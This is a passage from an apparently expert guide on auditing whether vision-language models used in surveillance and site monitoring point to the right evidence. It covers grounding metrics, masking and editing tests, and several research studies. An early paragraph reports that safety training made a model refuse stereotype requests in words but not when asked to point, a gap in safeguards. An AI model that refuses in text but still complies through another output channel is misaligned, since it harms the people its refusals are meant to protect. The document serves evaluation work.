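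Shayegani and colleagues think the cause is that safety training teaches models to refuse in words, while pointing is a separate skill learned from examples with coordinates. Their training experiments support this. After training on a mixture that included refusals to point, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 92.8% of the stereotype requests that asked for a location, up from 15.0%, and its general pointing ability hardly changed. When the safety data included only the written examples, the model refused none of these location requests, although it still refused 88.3% of the same requests in words. A buyer who tests only the written answers would therefore miss the problem.

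## How can an auditor measure whether a model points to the right place?

An auditor can measure this by marking the evidence region in a set of images and comparing it with the location that the model gives. The images should come from the cameras that the system will use. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each type of alert, write down what belongs to the evidence region and when a location counts as right.
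2. Have two people mark the region in every image, without seeing each other's marks or the model's output.
3. Add images in which the target is absent and images with lookalikes, such as a worker whose hood hides a helmet.
4. Ask the model for its answer and the location in the same request, keeping as close as possible to the wording that the system uses in operation.
5. Score the answer and the location for each image as a pair.

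The auditor should set the rules before running the model. Almost every choice in this procedure changes the score, and someone who already knows the results can easily pick the rule that makes the system look best.

### What to mark

*Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that marks evidence regions for training data. It extracts the shortest phrases an answer depends on, boxes what each phrase refers to in the image, and then checks the boxes. An auditor can do the same by hand. For the alert "worker near the excavator", the phrases are "worker" and "excavator", and the auditor also marks the ground between them.

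When an alert involves several objects, it is safer to score each one separately. For example, if an alert involves an excavator whose box covers 90,000 pixels and a worker whose box covers 4,000, a model that marks only the excavator covers 96% of the combined area but misses the person in danger. Hu and colleagues avoid a similar problem in training by giving every region the same weight, regardless of size.

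The rules for four alerts could look like this:

| Alert | Evidence region | The location is right if | Difficult images to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker without a helmet | The worker's head | A point falls on the bare head | A hood over a helmet; a site where everyone wears one |
| Worker near an excavator | Worker, whole machine, ground between them | The worker's and the machine's boxes both overlap enough with the true ones | A distant worker; an excavator with nobody nearby |
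| Customer pockets an item | Hand, item and pocket during the movement | The model picks the right person and moment | A customer who pockets their own phone |
| Abandoned bag | The bag, and the area around it after the owner leaves | The model picks the right bag and moment | A bag with its owner beside it; a litter bin |

### Which measure to use

Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the model's box and the true one as a share of the area they cover together, is the right measure when the exact extent of a box matters, for instance because software calculates a distance from it. However, an error of the same number of pixels lowers IoU more for small objects. Suppose a helmet's true box is 20 pixels square and the model's box is the same size but 7 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 13 × 20 = 260 pixels and together cover 400 + 400 − 260 = 540, so the IoU is 0.48,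 below the usual threshold of 0.5. For a box 200 pixels square, the same shift gives an IoU of 0.93, although a supervisor would find the helmet just as easily in both cases.

When a person will check every alert, the auditor usually only needs to test whether a point, such as the centre of the model's box, falls inside the evidence region. The shifted helmet box passes because its centre is still on the helmet. In a crowd, the auditor should use outlines instead of rectangles, because a point can lie inside two people's rectangles at once.

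If an alert leads to action against somebody, what matters most is whether the model chose the right person. Mundra and colleagues, who studied crowded images, count a box as correct if it overlaps more with the target than with any other object the annotators marked. Under this rule, an imprecise box on a small object can still pass, but a box around the wrong person fails. The rule requires annotators to mark everyone the model could confuse with the target.

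The choice of IoU threshold can also change which model looks best. In *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) gave models an image with a faulty caption and asked them to box the part of the image that showed the error. At a threshold of 0.3, GPT-5 came first, with 34.1% of its boxes correct against 30.8% for Qwen3-VL-30B. Qwen led by 22.8% to 17.4% at 0.5, and by 16.4% to 6.5% at 0.7. A buyer who needs only a rough location could reasonably prefer GPT-5, but one who needs tight boxes should prefer Qwen. A vendor who reports only one threshold may have chosen it because it favors their model.

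### Scoring the answer and the location together

Suppose an auditor tests a helmet monitor on 500 images, each with one worker who has no helmet on, and gets these (invented) results:

| | Region right | Region wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 310 | 110 | 420 |
| Answer wrong | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Total | 355 | 145 | 500 |

The model gives the right answer in 420 of 500 cases, an accuracy of 84%. Its grounded accuracy, which requires both the answer and the region to be right, is 62%, because 110 of those 420 answers come with a wrong region. This means 26% of its correct alerts would send a supervisor to the wrong place.

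An auditor cannot calculate grounded accuracy, the share of images where the model gets both the answer and the region right, from separate scores for each. If 84% of a model's answers and 71% of its regions are right, its grounded accuracy could be anywhere between 55% and 71%, depending on how the errors overlap. The auditor therefore has to keep the two results for each image together.

In the 45 images where only the region was right, the model found the worker but misjudged the head, perhaps because of a hood. More accurate pointing wouldn't fix those errors. The model answered correctly in 87% of the images where it found the region and in 76% of those where it didn't, so finding the worker was associated with only a modest gain in accuracy.

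### How the request changes the score

Mundra and colleagues built such a table for six small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and obtained the locations in two ways. In one version, they drew four boxes on the image and the model had to choose one. In the other, they left the image unchanged and the model had to write coordinates. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B show how much this matters:

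| How the model gave the location | Both right | Only answer right | Only location right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a marked box | 32.6% | 12.9% | 35.8% | 18.7% |
| Wrote coordinates | 14.5% | 33.3% | 9.9% | 42.2% |

The model answered about as many questions correctly in both versions (45.5% and 47.8%), but the location was wrong for 28% of its correct answers when it chose a box and for 70% when it wrote coordinates. A reader who saw only one row would judge the model's grounding very differently from a reader who saw only the other.

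The researchers also asked for the location without the question about the object. The six models then chose the right box in 53% to 59% of cases, but wrote the right coordinates in only 8% to 25%. Much of this gap arises because a guess is more likely to be right with boxes. With four marked boxes, a guess is right 25% of the time. An unmarked image typically contained about 14 annotated objects, and Mundra and colleagues put the success rate of a random choice among them at about 9%. The models did 2.1 to 2.4 times as well as guessing with boxes and 0.9 to 2.8 times as well with coordinates, where two of the six were no better than chance.

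Other differences between writing coordinates and choosing among marked boxes are harder to separate. A model may identify the right object but give the wrong coordinates, and the study counts an unusable location as wrong. Drawing boxes also changes the image and limits the model to four objects. An auditor should therefore obtain locations in the same way as the installed system and report the score expected from random guessing. If the system writes coordinates, a good result with marked boxes is little evidence that it will point to the right place.

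Even when the models chose the right box, they answered the question about the object correctly only 35% to 53% of the time.

Some systems return no location at all, so the auditor has to infer one. Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, did this by dividing photographs into segments, hiding different combinations of them and recording how much the answer changed. They treated the most influential segments as the model's location. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the average IoU with the true region was 0.30 with one segmentation tool, 0.38 with another and 0.45 with a third that had coarser settings. The model was the same each time, so the score depends partly on the tool. Azim and colleagues therefore do not attribute the low scores to the models.

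### An audit in which almost every box was useless

In *RAPTOR+*, Abioye, Khan and colleagues (2026) report the most striking gap between how accurately models answer and how accurately they locate the evidence. They tested models on 47 synthetic urgent referral forms for suspected bowel cancer, which imitated real forms with handwriting, crossings-out and missing entries. Each model had to read every field and draw a box around the evidence for it, so that a clinician could check the value.

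Claude Opus 4.6 read 95.2% of the fields correctly and gave boxes for 81.9% of them. But it got both the value and the box right for only 0.2%, counting a box as right if its IoU was above 0.5. Abioye and colleagues also tried a more lenient measure, the share of the model's box that lies inside the true region, and Claude scored 1.0%. A small box in the right place passes on this measure even if it covers only part of the evidence.

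Abioye and colleagues consider this worse than giving no boxes, because a clinician who relied on the boxes would look in the wrong place almost every time. I think they are right about any reviewer who trusts the boxes, but a reviewer who noticed the pattern would soon ignore them.

 

An error in converting coordinates could produce a similar pattern. The forms were 2,339 pixels high, so a 5% scaling error would move a box near the bottom by more than 100 pixels, well past the line it belongs to. The researchers converted each model's coordinates from its own format, but an auditor who gets such a result should still rule out a conversion error. One way is to ask the model to locate a few large, obvious shapes first.

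Other models did better on the lenient measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.2% on the strict measure and 41.4% on the lenient one, and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 8.0% and 60.9%. But Qwen3-VL-4B has a lenient score of 33.3% even though it gave boxes for only 1.3% of the fields, so the score can't be a share of all fields. It may be a share of the boxes the model gave. An audit should count a missing box as a failure, or at least report how often the model gave a box, because otherwise a model can score well by pointing only when the task is easy.

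After training on 176 other forms, Qwen3-VL-8B got both the value and the box right for 60.6% of fields, up from 6.2%.

On camera footage, as on forms, a model can give boxes with most of its answers without the boxes being useful. However, the percentages measured on forms don't apply to cameras. Most values on a form have a printed label next to them, and the evidence for a value is normally a short piece of text in one place. A street scene has no labels, people move and block each other from view, and an alert may depend on the distance between two objects. The gain from training may also be smaller on cameras, because the test forms had new layouts but asked for the same kinds of information as the training forms.

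### Locating an event in video

For video, the auditor has to score the moment as well as the place. *AnyGroundBench* (Otsubo, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on videos from five specialised fields: animals, industry, sports, surgery and public security. The benchmark has 2,042 videos and 3,525 descriptions of events. Averaged over the descriptions, the video is 47 seconds long and the event lasts 7.5 seconds.

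Each model had three tasks: to find when the event happens, to find where the object is in a clip cut to the event, and to do both at once in the full video. The table shows the share of cases in which the overlap with the correct answer reached 0.3, a lenient pass mark.

| Model | Security: when | Security: where | Security: both | Industry: when | Industry: where | Industry: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
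| GPT-6 Astra | 76.0% | 93.6% | 18.8% | 24.9% | 53.8% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.2% | 88.4% | 20.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.2% | 56.0% | 28.4% | 20.1% | 37.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.4% | 2.8% | 13.6% | 18.3% | 28.4% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 7.7% | 0.0% |

The best results on the combined task were 28.4% for security and 10.7% for industry. Otsubo and colleagues conclude that the strongest models can find the time and the place separately but struggle to align them. They may be right, but the scoring accounts for some of the gap between the separate and combined results. Under the usual definition, the combined score is the overlap in time multiplied by the average overlap in space. A model with an overlap of 0.5 in each would pass both separate tests but fail the combined one with a score of 0.25.

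Qwen3.8-27B passed the combined security task more often than the task of finding the object in a clip already cut to the event, even though the second task should be easier. Most likely, the different instructions changed how the model wrote its boxes, another sign that a location score depends on the request.

Training on examples from the field can improve one part of a model's answer and harm another. After one kind of training on the security videos, Qwen3-VL-8B found the right time in 83.6% of cases, more than GPT-6 Astra, but its location score fell from 3.6% to 2.4%. An operator who checked only the timing of alerts would see a clear improvement and miss the drop in the location score.

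Locating targets in fixed-camera footage may be harder than these figures suggest. The average target fills 10.6% of the picture, whereas a helmet 20 pixels square fills about 0.02% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame. Otsubo and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro generally did worse on smaller targets. The industrial videos come from cameras that workers wore during assembly and repairs, and the security videos include dashcam footage. The researchers warn that a good score does not show that a model is ready for surveillance or for judgements about particular people.

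### Absent targets and lookalikes

A model that always draws a box can do well on a test in which every image contains the target. An auditor can detect this by adding images without the target. The hardest of these show scenes where the target would normally be present, because the surroundings still suggest it.

In *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) tested questions with a false premise, such as "What color is the dog?" for a picture without a dog. They used pairs of images, one with the object and one with it edited out. People checked 120 pairs from one dataset and 115 from another to confirm that no object of the same kind remained. On the 120 pairs, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B answered correctly 66.8% of the time. Half of these images contained the object, so if the model got nearly all of those right, it accepted the false premise in about two thirds of the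 others.

The researchers then used a detector that reads the model's internal signals to pick out images where the object was probably missing. For those images, they told the model to check whether the object was there before answering. Accuracy rose to 89.0% on one dataset and from 83.4% to 95.6% on the other. On the same two datasets, a second model, Gemma 4 26B, improved from 80.0% to 93.4% and from 93.9% to 95.3%.

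These questions asked about properties, not locations, but "Where is the worker without a helmet?" also assumes that there is such a worker. If an auditor adds "or answer 'none' if there isn't one" to the test and the installed system has no such instruction, the auditor may get much better results than the operator will.

Models are even worse at reporting that a target is absent when the image contains similar objects. Some of Mundra and colleagues' counting questions asked how many objects matched a detailed description when none did. Averaged across the models, only a third of the answers were zero, because the models often counted similar objects. There were probably few such questions, so the exact figure is uncertain. An equivalent test for a shop would show a crowded aisle where several customers handle bags but none hides any goods.

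When the target is absent, the correct response is to give no box, and the auditor should report these images separately. Suppose the helmet test adds 500 images without a bare head, and the model correctly gives no box in 450 of them. Pooling all 1,000 images would raise grounded accuracy from 62% to 76%, although the model's pointing has not improved. Separate results would show that the model drew a box around somebody in 10% of the images where nobody had broken the rule.

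### Checking the annotations

People make mistakes when they mark images, and a careless auditor will blame the model for those mistakes. With small objects, even careful people can disagree. If one annotator draws the 20-pixel helmet box 3 pixels too far to the left and another draws it 4 pixels too far to the right, the boxes are offset by 7 pixels and have an IoU of 0.48. Each annotator would fail a test based on the other's box. The auditor should therefore score the annotators against each other with the same rule used for the model. If they often fail, the rule is too strict for the images.

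Disagreement about which object a description refers to is more serious. In Mundra and colleagues' study, the people who answered the questions flagged 6.91% of the descriptions as ambiguous or mismatched. After the team rewrote these, reviewers still disagreed about 2% of all descriptions, which the team discarded. Annotators could drop a question if the image did not show the answer, but not because it was hard. An audit needs the same rule, since the images that annotators find difficult may be the ones where the system fails. It also helps to have people outside the team take the test. In the study, six such people correctly answered about 89% of the questions about objects' properties in real photographs, so even a very good model should not be expected to reach 100%.

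Many benchmarks use a reviewer instead of a second independent annotator. For GAVEL, a reviewer checked each annotation and others inspected random samples. For AnyGroundBench, software proposed some of the boxes, people corrected them, and at least one more person checked the corrections. This saves time, but a reviewer who sees a plausible box may accept it without looking closely. When software proposes the boxes, the model under test may also make the same mistakes as the software, and the audit would then count those mistakes as correct.

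An auditor can measure how well reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to the work they review. If they catch 15 of 20 misplaced boxes, they perhaps also miss a quarter of the real errors of that kind. The auditor can also have two new people mark a random sample from scratch.

In the 110 images from the invented test where only the answer was right, some of the "wrong" regions may be annotation errors. To check, a third person can compare the model's box with the annotators' box, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. The same person should also check a sample of the 310 images where both the answer and the region were right, because correcting only the errors that count against the model can raise its score but never lower it.

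## How can an auditor test whether the answer depends on that place?

An auditor can change the evidence region and check whether the answer changes too. Masking hides the region, for example with a black rectangle over a worker's bare head. Editing alters it so that a different answer becomes right, for example by putting a helmet on that head. Either change can also affect the answer by making the picture look odd. The auditor therefore makes a similar change to a control region, an equally large area without the evidence, and subtracts its effect to get the net dependence.

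This test takes more work than looking at the model's box or attention map, but neither of those establishes that the answer depends on the region.

### Boxes that come after the decision

*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents JudiAct, a small model that checks whether an AI assistant can safely help with a request, often one about an image. JudiAct decides whether to allow the answer, add a warning, ask for more information, or refuse. It then produces boxes around the evidence if asked. On 32 test inputs, it chose the same action with and without this step, because boxes produced after the decision could not change it.

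JudiAct's decision may still have depended on what the boxes show, but the boxes can't prove it. The same is true of any monitoring system that raises an alarm first and locates the cause afterwards. Producing the box first doesn't prove this either, because the model can still base its answer on the rest of the picture.

### Attention and saliency maps

Saliency maps are heatmaps like the one that led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the source tag on the horse photographs. They can help auditors decide what to test, but in that case the proof came from editing the pictures.

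*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, gave a reason to require proof that an answer depends on the place a map highlights. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which erases what the network has learned, and then computed the maps again. Maps from some popular methods hardly changed, so they can't have explained what the network had learned, but other methods passed the test.

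Attention maps of current VLMs have a different problem. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026, *Look Where You Say You're Looking*) gave four open models 1,800 image-question pairs and measured how much attention each image patch received. They divided a region's share of the attention by its share of the image, so a value of 1 means that the region received attention in proportion to its size. The bottom row gives a similar measure for the regions that people had marked as important for the question.

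| | Outermost patches | Rest of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 |
| Regions people marked | 0.53 | 1.14 |

All four models gave the border more attention than its share of the image, while the regions that matter lay mostly further in. In every model, the patch with the highest value was in a corner. Most of the attention can still fall away from the border. For Qwen3-VL, the figures imply that the outermost patches make up about 29% of the image and receive about 34% of the attention.

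Earlier work that Berger and colleagues cite suggests that some image patches attract attention whatever the model is writing about. Surveillance footage often has a time stamp in a corner, and an auditor who sees a bright spot there on the attention map could conclude that the model relies on the time stamp, when that corner may be bright for every answer. The auditor can find out by masking the time stamp and checking whether the answer changes.

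A better match between a model's attention and its words doesn't prove that the answer depends on that place either. Berger and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B by rewarding it for attending to the objects it mentioned. After training, its answers were about a third shorter and referred to larger regions. When the researchers gave the model identical text from before and after training, the two attention heads used for the reward gave the mentioned regions 46.2% of their attention both times, although the average over all heads in that layer rose slightly. The model had mostly learned to write text that matched its existing attention.

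### The masking test

For a helmet monitor, the test could go like this:

1. Collect images in which the monitor correctly reported a bare head, and mark the head in each.
2. Make a copy of each image with the head hidden.
3. Make another copy with a control region hidden, such as the worker's boots, using a mask of the same size and colour.
4. Ask the same question about both copies, with the same settings.
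5. Record for each image which of the two masks changed the answer.

Suppose an auditor does this for 200 correct alarms and gets these (invented) results:

| | Control mask changes the answer | Control mask doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence mask changes the answer | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Evidence mask doesn't | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Hiding the head changed 60% of the answers and hiding the control region changed 15%, so the net dependence is 0.45. The 20 alarms that disappeared under both masks cancel out, so the auditor can also count only the alarms that disappeared under one mask, 100 for the head and 10 for the control region, and calculate (100 − 10)/200.

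The same two counts give a standard error of √(100 + 10 − (100 − 10)²/200)/200, or about 0.042. The margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 0.08, so the 95% interval is about 0.37 to 0.53.

That interval assumes 200 independent alarms. If they came from 40 video clips with five nearly identical frames each, and the frames in a clip always gave the same result, the auditor would effectively have only 40 observations, and the interval would widen to about 0.27 to 0.63. The auditor should sample whole clips, or whole days, when calculating the margin of error.

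A net dependence of 0.45 is solid evidence that the monitor uses the head, but it is not a good result, because the monitor still reported a missing helmet in 80 of the 200 images when the image didn't show whether there was one. It may have relied on something else about the worker, or it may answer "no helmet" whenever it can't find a helmet. An auditor should look through those 80 images, because the average doesn't show which explanation is right.

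An auditor can mask the region that people marked, to test whether the answer depends on the right evidence, or the box that the model drew, to test whether the answer depends on what the model points to. A monitor could do well on the first test and badly on the second. Its alarms would then depend on the right evidence, but its boxes would mislead the supervisor.

For an alarm about several things, the auditor should mask each one separately. A "worker near the excavator" alarm should stop when either the worker or the excavator is masked. If it continues when the worker is masked, the model is probably reacting to the excavator alone.

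### Do video models use the boxes they cite?

In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained small video models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, to write out steps before answering a question. Each step cites a time span and a box. They then applied the masking test by blacking out the boxes the models had cited and, as a control, boxes of the same size at random positions in the same frames.

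The two benchmarks were CLEVRER, which shows simulated objects that move and collide, and NExT-QA, which consists of real videos. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong. The top two rows each combine five models, though the two sets are not identical, and the bottom row combines two. The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.

| | Evidence masked | Control masked | Difference (points) |
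|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, cited boxes | 9.7% | 4.5% | 5.3 |
| NExT-QA, cited boxes | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.3 |
| NExT-QA, named objects in every frame | 10.2% | 5.5% | 4.7 |

On NExT-QA, hiding what the models cited made almost no more difference than hiding something at random. One model had a gap between the two of 8.9 points on CLEVRER and 0.3 on NExT-QA, so the larger effect on CLEVRER wasn't due to better models.

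The most likely reason is redundancy, since most of the evidence was still visible after the masking. Each model saw 16 frames per video. The NExT-QA models typically cited two of them, but the objects they named were visible in 14. When the researchers hid the named objects in all 16 frames, the difference rose to 4.7 points. It was 10.3 points for questions where the model had correctly answered "yes" to an option. The models' behaviour under the mask also fits this explanation, since in about 70% of steps they cited another box in the same frame instead of the blacked-out one.

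If a surveillance camera records a worker walking past for ten seconds without a helmet, hiding the head only in the frame that the system cites tests very little, because the other frames still show it. The auditor has to mask the head in every frame where it appears.

Checking the boxes' locations would not have revealed any of this. On NExT-QA, a detector matched about 60% of the cited boxes to the named object, compared with fewer than 20% of random boxes. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy say that the boxes pass a grounding check, but this is generous, since a person who looked at 301 of them found only 52% on the object. Fewer bad boxes would not have changed the result, because masking had almost no effect even when every box in an answer matched the detector's.

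A control can remove some of the evidence, which can make a model look less dependent on the cited area than it is. This happened in the study on NExT-QA, where the boxes were so large that the random ones covered almost 40% of the cited area. But in the cases where the random boxes missed the cited area completely, the difference was still at most 0.6 points.

CLEVRER had the opposite problem because its scenes are mostly empty, so a random box usually hides only background. A model may react more to losing any object than to losing background, so the researchers looked separately at cases where the control hid another object. The difference persisted for four of the five models but almost disappeared for the fifth, whose boxes rarely marked the right object. On a building site, a boot or another worker's head would be a better control for hiding a head than a patch of sky.

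Many answers did not depend on the video. When the researchers made every frame black, only 48% of the correct answers on CLEVRER and 29% on NExT-QA became wrong. An auditor should run this test first, because it takes little work and helps interpret the other figures. Even among the NExT-QA answers that did depend on the video, hiding the cited boxes changed 4.5%, barely more than the 3.9% changed by the control.

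Even a clear difference doesn't establish that a model uses the steps it writes to reach its answer. In CLEVRER, models that wrote no steps depended on the same evidence. The NExT-QA result was also predictable, as Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge, because the training examples cited objects at only a moment or two, although those objects stayed in view. They tested only models they had trained themselves, so the figures don't estimate how commercial systems would perform. But the results do show that a model can cite relevant boxes that its answers barely depend on.

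### Editing the image so that the truth changes

Hiding the worker's head leaves no right answer to whether the worker is wearing a helmet, but adding a helmet to the picture makes "no helmet" wrong. Zhou's pairs of pictures, which show the same worker near an excavator and far from it, are another example of changing the right answer.

The auditor uses the same tool to make two edited copies of each image. The first edit changes the correct answer, and the second is of similar size but leaves the correct answer the same, such as recolouring the worker's trousers. Net dependence is again the difference between the rates at which the model's answer changes after the two edits. The first edit should add helmets in some images and remove them in others, because a model that tends towards one answer may respond correctly to only one of these changes.

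An auditor can also ask a question whose answer the edit shouldn't change. He and colleagues did something similar with two photographs of a lifting sling, one of which showed visible fraying. A user who wants to lift a load with the frayed sling needs a warning, but one who wants to use it in a lesson without a load does not. A model that warns about every frayed sling would react to the evidence without using it correctly. JudiAct judged the risk correctly for all four combinations of picture and request in 39 of 120 such groups, while Qwen3-VL-4B, the model it is based on, did so in one.

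Cases where the answer should change need a separate score. He et al. tested models on 170 pairs in which a small change affects how the picture and the request combine. The right action stayed the same in 100 pairs and changed in 70. The table shows how often each model chose the right action for both halves of a pair. The figures for the 70 pairs come from adding up the paper's more detailed counts.

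| | All 170 pairs | The 70 pairs where the right action changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always "allow" | 81 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 83 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86 | 5 |
| JudiAct | 83 | 18 |

A program that always answers "allow" does about as well overall as any of the models. Only the right-hand column shows that JudiAct, whose training included such pairs, follows changes better than the other models, though it still failed on 52 of the 70 pairs.

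### When the model doesn't notice the edit

If an auditor adds a small grey helmet to a distant worker in an image and the model still reports a bare head, the model may be ignoring the image, or it may have looked at the head and missed the helmet. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examines this problem. Its test, GroundJudge, is for models that judge text about images, not for models that analyze camera footage. Developers use these judges to filter training data and to choose between other models' answers.

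Each case starts with an image and a text that contains one false claim about it, for example that the tallest bar in a chart is blue. The researchers edit the image to make the claim true and leave the text unchanged. A judge that uses the image should change its verdict on the text. As a control, they re-save the original image without changing its content. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the rate at which verdicts change after the edit minus the rate at which they change after the control. A judge that ignores the image scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

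Khanbayov and Kurban argue against reporting this score alone. Their second measure uses only the unedited image. The judge scores the text with the false claim and a version with the correct claim, and the measure is how often the correct version scores higher. If the two versions are equally plausible as text, a judge that doesn't use the image will score the correct one higher at most half the time. A judge that does clearly better must be using the image, whatever its VGS.

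Gemini-3.5-Flash, the most recent of the nine judges in the main test, had the highest VGS (0.70) and detected 87% of the errors on unedited images. About 0.03 of the 0.17 gap between these figures comes from verdicts that also changed under the harmless edit. The remaining 0.14 is the paper's estimate of the drop in how often the judge read the relevant detail correctly, from about 87% of the original images to 73% of the edited ones. A VGS of 0.70 therefore doesn't show that Gemini ignores the image in 30% of cases.

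This calculation rests on three assumptions:

1. The judge reads one detail in the image, and its verdict depends on the image only through whether that detail agrees with the text.
2. The correct and the false version are equally plausible as text, and the judge scores them in the same way, so only the image can separate them.
3. When the judge misreads the original image, it never happens to see exactly what the false claim describes.

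Under the first two assumptions, the judge prefers the correct text whenever it reads the original image correctly, so the detection rate equals its reading accuracy on the originals. If the third also holds, the judge changes its verdict on the false claim whenever it reads the edited image correctly. The difference between the two rates, after subtracting the effect of the harmless edit, is then the drop in reading accuracy.

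The third assumption fails for anything with only two possible values, such as whether a worker wears a helmet. If a judge mistakes a bare head for a helmet and the auditor then adds a real helmet, the judge's verdict stays the same even though it is correct for the edited image. An auditor of a helmet monitor can still report both measures, but can't subtract one from the other to find how many edits the model missed.

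The same limitation applies to two of the study's four datasets, HallusionBench with 104 cases and MathVista with 16. In a third, ScienceQA with 22 cases, one judge preferred the correct text 64% of the time without the image. That could be chance with so few cases, but the researchers accept that the texts may still contain clues to which one is correct. ChartQA, with 100 cases, is therefore the only sizeable dataset where the calculation clearly applies. Gemini's 0.70 and 0.87 are averages over all four datasets, apparently weighted equally, so the 38 cases in the two smallest would count as much as the 204 in the other two.

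The basic pattern, a detection rate at least as high as the VGS, is more robust than the calculation. It held in 35 of 36 combinations of nine judges and four datasets. The researchers had noticed the pattern before they worked out a theory to explain it, so they wrote down a prediction for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before testing that judge. The prediction held on all four datasets.

In six of the 36 combinations, the VGS was below 0.20 even though the judge detected more than half of the errors. Khanbayov and Kurban call these false alarms about the judge, because an auditor could have rejected a model that does use the image. In their clearest example, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every error on ScienceQA but had a VGS of 0.

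Llama did respond to the edit in that example. According to the paper's appendix, its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 when the image changed, but rarely crossed the threshold at which the study counts a new verdict. A camera monitor can behave the same way. Moving the worker shifted the hazard scores of Zhou's models but often left their answer at HAZARD. An auditor should therefore record the model's confidence, if the system provides it, as well as its answer.

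Another result casts doubt on the explanation that judges miss the edits. If they did, larger edits should be easier to notice and produce higher scores. The researchers tested this by changing the bars in the charts by different amounts. The score did not rise with the size of the edit for three of the four judges, and it barely changed for the fourth.

For a camera system, the practical advice still holds. Before editing any images, the auditor can present the model with a true and a false statement about the same frame, such as "the worker on the left has no helmet" and "the worker on the left has a helmet", and check which one it rates higher. The two results together could mean the following:

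| Follows the edits? | Detects errors on the original images? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The answer depends on the evidence |
| No | Yes | The model uses the image but missed the edits, or its answer has a high threshold |
| No | No | The model ignores the evidence or can't make it out |
| Yes | No | The edit is easier to see than the original detail, or the model reacts to traces of editing |

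If the model does neither, larger or closer views of the same objects can help to separate poor eyesight from indifference to the picture.

### Traces of masks and edits

Black rectangles are rare in ordinary photographs, so models may react to them unpredictably. In the NExT-QA test that hid objects in every frame, the control masks alone covered about 9% of the picture and made 5% to 6% of correct answers wrong. A mask can also add false evidence. A black patch over a bare head might look like a dark cap, and a mask that follows an object's outline leaves a silhouette, as in the study by Lan and colleagues. An auditor can repeat the test with a blur or a patch of the surrounding background instead. If the net dependence changes a lot, it partly reflects the kind of mask.

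Editing software leaves subtler traces, such as smooth patches or odd edges, and a model that reacts to them could appear to follow the evidence. Saving the image again doesn't control for this, because it involves no editing. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore also used their editing tool on an irrelevant part of the picture and recalculated the scores. For the eight older judges, the VGS changed by 0.025 on average and by 0.125 at most. The largest change was on the dataset with 16 cases, where it amounts to two verdicts. The paper contradicts itself on whether this check covered Gemini-3.5-Flash, so that model's score of 0.70 may partly reflect a reaction to editing traces.

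This control could miss a model that responds to editing traces only in the part of the picture that matters to its answer. For a helmet monitor, the auditor could edit the head without changing the correct answer, such as by replacing a white helmet with a yellow one. If the model's answer changes, it is responding to the editing or the colour.

The most basic requirement is that the edit changes the correct answer. This is harder with photographs than with charts. Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to recolour objects in everyday photographs, but after seven rounds of improvements people accepted only 70% of the results. The researchers had required 95%, so they left the photographs out. Of the 30 failed edits they examined, 16 were too faint to see, seven were in scenes that contained another object like the edited one, and seven didn't clearly affect the object named in the text.

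People who don't know the purpose of an edit should answer the monitor's question for every edited image, and the auditor should discard the images they get wrong. The auditor must do this before testing the model, or may be tempted to discard images on which it does badly. But if most of the discarded images show small, distant workers, as they did in Zhou's study, the test may overestimate how well the model uses the evidence in site-camera images, where such workers are common.

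## Which step inside the model is at fault, and what repairs it?

When a monitoring model still reports a bare head after an auditor has edited a helmet into the image, an engineer has to find out which step to repair. The model may have encoded the image too coarsely to tell a helmet from hair. It may have picked the wrong worker, or picked the right one but output coordinates that miss him. Or it may have detected the helmet and given the usual answer anyway.

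An auditor can often tell these faults apart by changing the input, without access to the model's internals:

| Fault | Sign | Repair that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse encoding | An enlarged crop from the original frame corrects the answer, but blacking out the surroundings doesn't | Crops or higher resolution |
| Wrong region | Blacking out the surroundings corrects the answer, with the evidence at its original size | Marking the region, or training the model to find it |
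| Wrong coordinates | The model picks the right object among numbered boxes but writes coordinates that miss it | Letting it choose a detector's box, or reading the location from its attention |
| Unused evidence | The model states each relevant fact correctly but still gives the wrong verdict | Training that rewards dependence, or a fixed rule |

A person should first look at the evidence region at full size. If they can't tell whether there is a helmet, the camera is too far away and no change to the model will help. The auditor should also run the tests on pictures the model got right, because each change can make some correct answers wrong.

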